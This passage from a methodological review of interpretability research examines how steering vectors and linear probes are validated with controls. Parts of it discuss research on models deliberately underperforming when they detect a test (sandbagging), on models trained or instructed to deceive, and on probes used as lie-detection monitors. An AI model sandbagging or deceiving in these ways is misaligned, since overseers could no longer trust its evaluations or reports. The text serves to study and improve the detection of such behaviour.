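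Different refusal vectors can also produce the same behaviour through different internal changes. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared two refusal-related directions with a cosine of 0.25 and found that their effects on behaviour were indistinguishable. One moved the model's internal features towards their usual pattern during refusals, while the other produced a pattern dominated by features linked to how a reply opens.

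Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason why behaviour can't determine a unique vector. For a small change in the activations, the change in the output scores is approximately Jv, where v is the steering vector and J is a matrix of sensitivities. If a vector n has no effect on the output, so that Jn = 0, then

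J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and v and v + n steer the model equally well. This proves less than it may seem to. The two vectors share the component that affects the output, so a researcher could still ask what that component represents. The argument also requires directions with no effect at all, whereas a real model may only have directions with very small effects.

Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that very different vectors can steer equally well. They compared a difference of means with a principal component for five traits in two models. In one case, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54 but gave similar sentiment scores. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect, and ruling that out would require a comparison with the unsteered model.

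Steering may also put a model in a state that it would never reach from a prompt. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves, under certain assumptions, that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. This alone doesn't make steered activations unrealistic, because prompts are discrete and can reach only isolated points in a continuous space. The interpretation of steering results depends on how far the steered activations are from the nearest natural ones, and whether the model behaves similarly at both.

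### Testing 950 concepts against a dictionary

Researchers can check what a steering vector represents by comparing it with the features of a sparse autoencoder. If the vector represents a concept, that concept's feature should rank among those most similar to it. In *Behavior Is Not Representation* (ICML 2026), Shukla made this comparison for 950 concepts in the small model Gemma-2-2B-IT.

Across four steering methods and five layers, the right feature was in the top 20 in at most 0.4 per cent of cases, which was not significantly above chance. If the dictionary had 16,384 features, like one used by Joad and colleagues, a random ranking would succeed in 0.12 per cent of cases. For 950 concepts, that is about one success, compared with about four at 0.4 per cent. The vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour but were nearly orthogonal to the features for their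 concepts. Simpler methods produced vectors that mostly resembled features for formatting and syntax.

This is evidence against treating steering success as proof of a vector's meaning only if the autoencoder's features are a fair standard for judging that meaning. A concept might be split across many features, which would make each one harder to recover, but splitting alone can't easily explain a rate as low as 0.4 per cent. If a vector consisted of 100 equally strong features, a given one would be in the top 20 about 20 per cent of the time. It would take 5,000 such features to reduce this to 0.4 per cent.

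Poor matches between concepts and features are a more likely problem. A feature that is active when a concept appears in the input may have little effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selected features by their effect on the output and nearly tripled their steering scores on AxBench, a benchmark that supplied some of Shukla's concepts. A vector built to influence the output might therefore match a different feature from the one assigned to its concept.

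The labels may also be wrong. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats successful steering as a way to confirm what a feature represents. That is reasonable for evaluating labels, but using labels confirmed this way to test whether steering reveals meaning would be circular.

Joad and colleagues got a very different result for refusal directions, which they rebuilt from selected autoencoder features with average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97. But they chose features that distinguished refused requests from answered ones, the same contrast that defined the directions. Shukla required a match with a feature assigned to the concept beforehand, which is much harder. Neither result shows how often a correct steering vector would pass such a test. A researcher could estimate this by building vectors from texts that strongly activate a known feature, then checking how often the test recovers that feature.

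### When classification, steering and removal disagree

A 2023 forum post, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, compared several methods for finding directions in Llama-2-7b-chat, using pairs of sentences in which one described a more pleasant situation than the other. It tested each direction by using it to classify new pairs, steer the sentiment of generated text, and remove information about pleasantness from the activations.

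Logistic regression classified most accurately, at about 83 per cent. The direction found by subtracting the activation for "Hate" from that for "Love" reached about 78 per cent. Random directions reached about 60 per cent, so these scores are less impressive than they look. Logistic regression was significantly worse than the other methods at steering in later layers, which the researchers attribute to correlations that help classification but don't affect the output.

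To test removal, they projected out each direction and trained a new classifier on the altered activations. Projecting out the logistic regression or "Love" minus "Hate" direction made no visible difference. Projecting out the difference of means or the first principal component of the paired differences removed much more information about the concept. A vector can therefore classify and steer well even when most of that information remains after the vector is projected out.

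However, the removal test favours the difference of means, because projecting it out is guaranteed to make any linear classifier fail on the same data. The researchers trained the new classifier on separate data, and its accuracy then rose above 50 per cent. Even so, the difference of means did well partly because of this guarantee, so its success doesn't show that the model uses that direction.

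*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar gap between detecting a behaviour in activations and steering it. Across 50 behaviours, the distance between the average activations for positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked, so a large, easily detected difference is a poor reason to expect that steering will control a behaviour.

### Detecting awareness of a test

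Evaluation awareness is another safety case in which a direction that detected a concept did not control the model's behaviour. A model that recognises a test might hide dangerous abilities by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. If one direction represented this awareness and caused the sandbagging, researchers could monitor or suppress that direction. An independent researcher tested this idea on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and described the test in a 2026 forum post.

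The researcher computed a direction as the difference in mean activations between prompts that presented a question as part of an evaluation and prompts that presented it as ordinary use. Both kinds appeared in benchmark format and in natural language, so format alone could not separate them. The layer 24 direction had an AUROC of about 0.99 on new questions when the framing used the same wording, but 0.64 when the framing was reworded, about the same as the controls. The layer 12 direction scored 0.90 with the reworded framing. The layer 24 direction probably responded to specific phrases, while the layer 12 direction responded to something more general.

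The researcher then steered a model that had been told to sandbag. At layer 12, going from the strongest negative to the strongest positive setting changed accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, and the effect did not significantly exceed those of 24 random vectors (p = 0.20). At layer 24, accuracy changed by 11.3 points, but in the wrong direction and by no more than random vectors could produce. Without those controls, a researcher might have mistaken the layer 24 change for evidence of a causal link between evaluation awareness and sandbagging.

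Awareness may still affect sandbagging despite this result. The steering was so weak that it barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts, and the researcher suggests repeating the test at higher strengths. The model was also explicitly told to underperform, so it didn't need to recognise a test to do so. A model that sandbags only when it detects an evaluation would allow a better test of the link.

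The direction also failed to predict which questions the model would deliberately get wrong, with an AUROC of 0.54 at layer 24, but the labels were doubtful. One method labelled an answer as sandbagging if the model answered correctly when told to be honest and incorrectly when told to sandbag. Another checked whether small random changes to the model's weights restored the correct answer. The two methods agreed on only 82 of 153 questions, or 54 per cent. The first labelled 100 of the 153 as sandbagging, and if the second had labelled the same share at random, they would have agreed on about 55 per cent. At least one of the methods therefore probably failed to identify sandbagging on individual questions, so the low AUROC is weak evidence about the direction.

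## Which control rules out which artifact?

Each control tests only one or two explanations for a good score, so no single control can establish what a direction represents. Some controls rerun the analysis where there is no real effect to detect. Others keep the concept but remove its correlation with a suspected confound.

| Artifact | Control | Result that counts against the claim | Claims it threatens most |
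|---|---|---|---|
| Barred or shortlisted answers | Score with and without the exclusions | Accuracy collapses when every word can win | Word analogies, arithmetic on activations |
| Clusters that mimic a relation | Re-pair the examples at random | Mismatched pairs have equally parallel offsets | Parallel offsets |
| Normalising or whitening | Repeat with raw coordinates, random vectors and nonsense concepts | Nonsense gives the same angles | Independence of two concepts |
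| Projection fitted to the labels | Shuffle the labels and refit every step; test on held-out pairs | Shuffled labels give an equally tidy picture | Structure found after "cleaning" |
| Choice of layer, token, sign or threshold | Choose on separate data | The advantage disappears on the final test | Probes tested on few examples |
| Wording that gives away the label | Train a classifier on the prompt or text alone | It does as well as the probe | Honesty, deception, awareness of a test |
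| Confound that accompanies the concept | Use a test set where the two conflict | AUROC falls below 0.5 | Truth, deception |
| Narrow training data | Hold out whole topics, wordings or types of lie | The score falls towards chance | General lie detectors |
| Information already in the input | Run the same analysis on an untrained network | The untrained network scores about as well | What a model has learned |
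| Disturbance from any added vector | Steer with random and unrelated vectors of the same length | They change behaviour as much | Refusal and other steering results |

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can score well because the activations contain the concept or because the probe is flexible enough to learn the task from almost anything. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to distinguish these two explanations. Its probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

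Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0, and a small neural network scored 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5. The two were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the neural network could learn nearly any assignment of tags, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Selectivity also depends on the representation. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 per cent) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), plausibly because individual words are harder to identify in the second layer. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that random tags make the task unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it has only one tag in the control task, so the best strategy is simply to memorise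 each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that one method reached 74 per cent accuracy on random tags, which would make it the least selective tested, although the study's other evidence suggested the opposite.

More recent control tasks target a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. Copying activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success but removed any other link between activations and success. All 50 probes beat this control, by about 0.27 in AUROC on average.

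For an honesty probe, the equivalent control would shuffle labels only among replies to the same system prompt. If the prompt determines the label, as in the training data of several existing probes, this shuffle changes nothing and selectivity is zero. Before training a probe, a researcher can therefore find out that the data can't separate honesty from the prompt.

### Shuffled labels and p-values

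A permutation test turns the shuffled-label control into a p-value. The researcher runs the analysis once with the real labels and B times with shuffled ones, then computes

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as well) / (1 + B)

If the labels had nothing to do with the activations, the real labelling and the B shuffled ones would be equally likely, so the real one would have a 1/(B + 1) chance of scoring highest. The added 1 counts the real labelling. Without it, p would be zero whenever no shuffle matched the real score, even after only five shuffles. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) notes that the test is valid for any B, and that B only limits how small p can get. The minimum is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100.

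Each time researchers shuffle the labels, they have to repeat every step that uses them. This includes refitting any projection, choosing the best layer again, and recomputing any whitening based on the variation within each class. Whitening based on all the activations together doesn't use the labels, so it stays the same.

Florian Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, measured how leaving steps out of a statistical test affects its results, using probes meant to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark during training. In simulations with no real effect, a method that resampled the test items but kept the fitted probe fixed gave false positives up to 9 per cent of the time. A permutation test that refitted the probe did so 2 per cent of the time. But that test still kept a correction for surface differences fixed, and it gave one apparently significant result (p = 0.0075). The p-value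 rose to 0.0745 once the calculation included the uncertainty in the correction.

Shuffled labels also provide a baseline for real scores. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for correct medical answers had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.77. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.488 across all layers, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one case. A fair baseline for a best-layer score is therefore the best-layer score from shuffled labels, not the average across layers.

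Researchers can also shuffle only the training labels and score the resulting direction against the real test labels. This tests whether the training labels mattered, since a meaningless direction may still separate an easy test set. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, applied this control to difference-of-means directions for evaluation awareness. Each direction was the average of many paired differences, so Noël shuffled the labels by flipping the sign of randomly chosen differences. The score was the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer. In eight comparisons with published results, the meaningless directions reached 70 to 116 per cent of the published score.

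Noël also tested refusal directions. Across both concepts, only three of 11 combinations of model and concept beat their meaningless directions by two standard deviations. The other eight directions may still be meaningful. A classifier that only counted words separated each test set with an AUROC of 0.993, so many directions could have separated them. The refusal directions were also already close to an AUROC of 1, which left little room to beat the control. A new test set would be more informative than more shuffles.

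### Untrained networks and the dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should do a similar check by running their whole method on a network with random weights. If the method finds the concept there too, its success on the trained network is poor evidence that training produced the concept.

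One study compared probes trained on BERT, an early language model, with probes trained on 100 copies of the model with random weights. The probes used the model's activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative. At every layer, the probes on BERT did much better than guessing, but at no layer did they do significantly better than the probes on the random copies.

Random weights don't erase the input. Suppose each word w has a random vector e_w and appears n_w times in a review of T words. Leaving out word order, the average input vector is Σ n_w e_w / T, and a probe u reads

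Σ n_w (u · e_w) / T

The probe is acting as a weighted word count. With enough training reviews, it can give "awful" a negative weight even though the network has never learned any English. This probe score is therefore not evidence of anything beyond the words, though BERT may still represent sentiment.

The researcher has to decide which weights to randomise. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues predicted the coordinates of places from a small trained model's representations of their names, and compared the results with those from copies that kept the model's word vectors but had random later layers. The word vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance. Random layers lowered this to 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Training the later layers therefore helped, but most of the geographical information was already in the word vectors, which a comparison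 with a fully random network would not have shown.

Truth probes should easily pass the untrained-network control on new topics, because an untrained network has no information about whether Denver is in Vietnam. Probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions are more likely to fail it, since even random layers may carry traces of the word "dishonest" forward to the reply.

Méloux and colleagues also suggest randomly rotating the activations. This control can't expose a problem with an ordinary linear probe, because refitting the probe on the rotated activations applies the same rotation to the probe and leaves every score unchanged.

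### New wordings and separate data

Training a classifier on the text alone is the quickest way to find out whether wording predicts the labels. If the classifier scores high, the probe's test results can't rule out that the probe relies on wording, though they don't prove that it does. The researcher then needs examples in which the wording, or another confound, conflicts with the concept.

Testing a direction on new examples with the same wording doesn't rule out that the direction depends on that wording. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and put all 36 combinations around identical tasks. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different wordings had a mean cosine of 0.37. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, the correlation between a model's size and its score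 ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on the wording. Adding wordings would have made the comparison between models much more reliable, but adding test questions would hardly have helped.

Researchers comparing several prompts also have to decide whether to refit the probe for each one. Jayabahu tested 14 versions of a prompt that told a model to deceive rivals. Truth probes refitted for each version had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. A low refitted score can therefore come from a change in the probe instead of the model. But fixed probes can fail too. When the model had to work out the answer instead of reading it in the prompt, a fixed probe fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Reporting both results makes it easier to identify why a score changed.

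Researchers also need separate data to choose the layer, sign and threshold. In the split-half check by Natarajan and colleagues, the same probe ranked first in all ten splits of a dataset of instructed lies. On another dataset, where probes did poorly, the rankings in the two halves had a correlation of only 0.20, so choosing the best probe there was mostly guesswork.

### What to compare a steering vector with

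*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) also split its data when steering four models on seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. It used one part to build each vector, another to choose the layer and strength, and a third to test the final choice. The steering effects carried over well to new data, but the finding that steering did little damage carried over less well. Of the settings that seemed to lower ability-test scores by at most one percentage point, only 37.5 per cent both kept the steering effect and stayed within that limit on new data.

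Raj then compared the chosen vectors with three kinds of control: random vectors of equal length, vectors derived from shuffled labels, and vectors that disturbed the model's output on unrelated text by the same amount. The chosen vectors changed behaviour substantially more than all three. The third kind is a useful addition because two vectors of equal length can disrupt a model to very different degrees.

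Comparing a steering vector only with random vectors can make its effect look more specific than it is. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models towards a task and compared the intended vector with others of equal length. In Llama, the intended vector had an effect of 0.82 and the others at most 0.09. In Qwen, the intended vector had an effect of 0.54 and a random one 0.18, but three vectors with other structure had effects between 0.61 and 0.67.

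A perfect probe score can't replace this comparison. In a model trained to deceive, Jayabahu found a direction that predicted the true answer with an AUROC of 1.000. Adding that direction to the activations made at most two of 1,000 false answers truthful at the layers and strengths tested.

### Levels of evidence

Gupta and colleagues propose matching each claim to one of three kinds of evidence:

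- Behavioural evidence (L1) establishes what a model does, for example how often it agrees with a user's false belief in a given test.
- Functional evidence (L2) establishes that the behaviour reliably has a safety-relevant effect, such as misleading actual users, in realistic settings.
- Causal-mechanistic evidence (L3) establishes why the behaviour occurs, using interventions and tests of other explanations.

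Not every study has to work through these levels in order. L1 can be enough to justify monitoring a model, L2 strengthens the case for restricting its use, and L3 suits arguments that a system will stay safe in new conditions. Researchers should weaken any claim they lack the evidence for.

The scheme was designed for claims about behaviour, so a probe's AUROC has no obvious place in it, but Gupta and colleagues say clearly that probe accuracy is not causal evidence. They cite Arditi and colleagues' refusal experiments as an example of L3, partly because removing the direction left general abilities almost intact. That check rules out general damage and supports the claim that the direction affects refusal, but it doesn't show that no other direction does.

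Gupta and colleagues address the objection that waiting for strong evidence could be dangerous when the possible harm is catastrophic. They reply that uncertain evidence can justify precautions, as long as nobody presents it as settled. By the same reasoning, an unreliable deception probe may still be worth running as a monitor if false alarms do little harm, but the absence of an alarm would be a poor reason to trust a model.

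### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers train a difference-of-means probe on honest and dishonest instructions and report an AUROC of 0.95 on new replies. They claim that the model represents honesty as a direction and that the probe uses that direction to detect lies.

| Control | Invented result | What the researchers can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose the layer and tokens on separate data | AUROC 0.94 | The same claim, with a slightly lower score |
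| 2. Shuffle the training labels 99 times and repeat every step | Best shuffle 0.81, p = 0.01 | The probe learned something from its labels |
| 3. Train a classifier on the system prompt alone | AUROC 1.00 | The probe separates replies to honest and dishonest instructions |
| 4. Put true and false replies after the same prompt | AUROC 0.74 | The probe also responds to something in the replies |
| 5. Make the true replies break a formatting rule | AUROC 0.31 | The probe responds more to following instructions than to truth |
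| 6. Retrain with conflicting examples and repeat the controls | 0.86 with the same prompt, 0.84 with a new formatting rule | A new probe separates true from false replies, even when the true ones break such rules |
| 7. Repeat the same-prompt test on an untrained network | AUROC 0.52 | This ability depends on the model's training |
| 8. Hold out whole types of lie | Role-play 0.83, deliberate underperformance 0.57 | The probe works on instructed lies and role-play |
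| 9. Steer with the new direction | 9 points fewer false answers; at most 3 for 19 random vectors, but 8 for a politeness vector | The direction affects answers, but not in a way specific to honesty |

After step 3, the researchers might try to rescue the original claim by relabelling each reply according to whether the model actually lied. Suppose it lies in 4 per cent of replies to honest instructions and 76 per cent of replies to dishonest ones. By a formula from Jayabahu, the old and new labels agree on

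½ × [(1 − 0.04) + 0.76] = 86 per cent

of replies. A detector that recognised only the instruction would flag 95 per cent of the lies (0.76 out of 0.80) and 20 per cent of the honest replies (0.24 out of 1.20). Its AUROC would be

0.5 + (0.95 − 0.20)/2 = 0.875

so even a score of 0.87 on real lies wouldn't show that the probe detects lying.

Step 6 needs a new formatting rule because the researchers used the result of step 5 to redesign the training data. Step 6 also produces a different probe, so the results of the earlier controls don't apply to it. The final claim is that a linear probe ranks false replies above true ones with an AUROC of 0.86 when both follow the same prompt. This is useful, but it is about falsehood, not honesty.

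### When a control misses or removes too much

Controls only test for confounds that someone has thought of. On one model, a probe passed all three of von Klinski and colleagues' confound tests almost perfectly, but it failed when true and false answers followed the same persona prompt.

Some controls also remove part of the concept being measured. If a prompt makes a model intend to deceive, that intention is present whether the reply inserted after the prompt is true or false. A perfect detector of intention would then separate true replies from false ones with an AUROC of 0.5, as would a detector of the prompt's wording. The same-prompt test in step 4 is therefore fair to a probe for falsehood but not to a probe for intention. To test a probe for intention, researchers would have to change the model's reason to deceive while keeping the wording nearly the same.

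It can also be unclear whether something is a confound, so researchers have to define the concept before they decide what to control for. The word "awful" is a shortcut if the question is whether BERT understands a whole review, but it is also evidence that the review is negative. Following instructions is a confound for truth, but it is part of what happens when a model lies because a user told it to.

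A control's result can depend on choices such as the prompt format. Noël re-examined a published study whose code contained two prompt formats, with no record of which had produced the results. The smallest model's score was 2.07 standard deviations above the shuffled-label control in one format and 0.18 in the other. Corrections also add noise. In four of Braun's tests, the correction for surface differences varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the shuffled-label scores. A failed control can therefore mean that the study was too small to detect a real effect.

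### Which controls every paper can afford

Using only activations they have already saved, researchers can choose the layer on separate data, shuffle labels, re-pair examples and repeat a geometric analysis without whitening. Twenty shuffles are enough for a p-value below 0.05. A text-only classifier doesn't need the language model, and scoring analogies with and without exclusions takes one extra line of code. Readers can reasonably expect every paper to include the relevant controls.

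An untrained-network control requires new activations but no training, so it also takes little compute for small models. Noël's main experiments, with ten models and 36 wordings, took about six hours on one consumer graphics card. Testing a second wording of the prompts should therefore be standard too, at least for models of that size.

Steering controls take more compute because the model has to generate new answers for every vector. Adding 19 random vectors makes an experiment take about 20 times as much compute, though researchers can run them only at the layer and strength they finally choose. Test sets in which a confound conflicts with the concept take the most human work. Von Klinski and colleagues had an AI model generate and refine most of the questions for their 15 characters, but they wrote the first examples themselves, and one of them checked every question they kept. Not all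 researchers need to build such a set, but those who propose a probe as a lie detector should at least test it on the existing ones.
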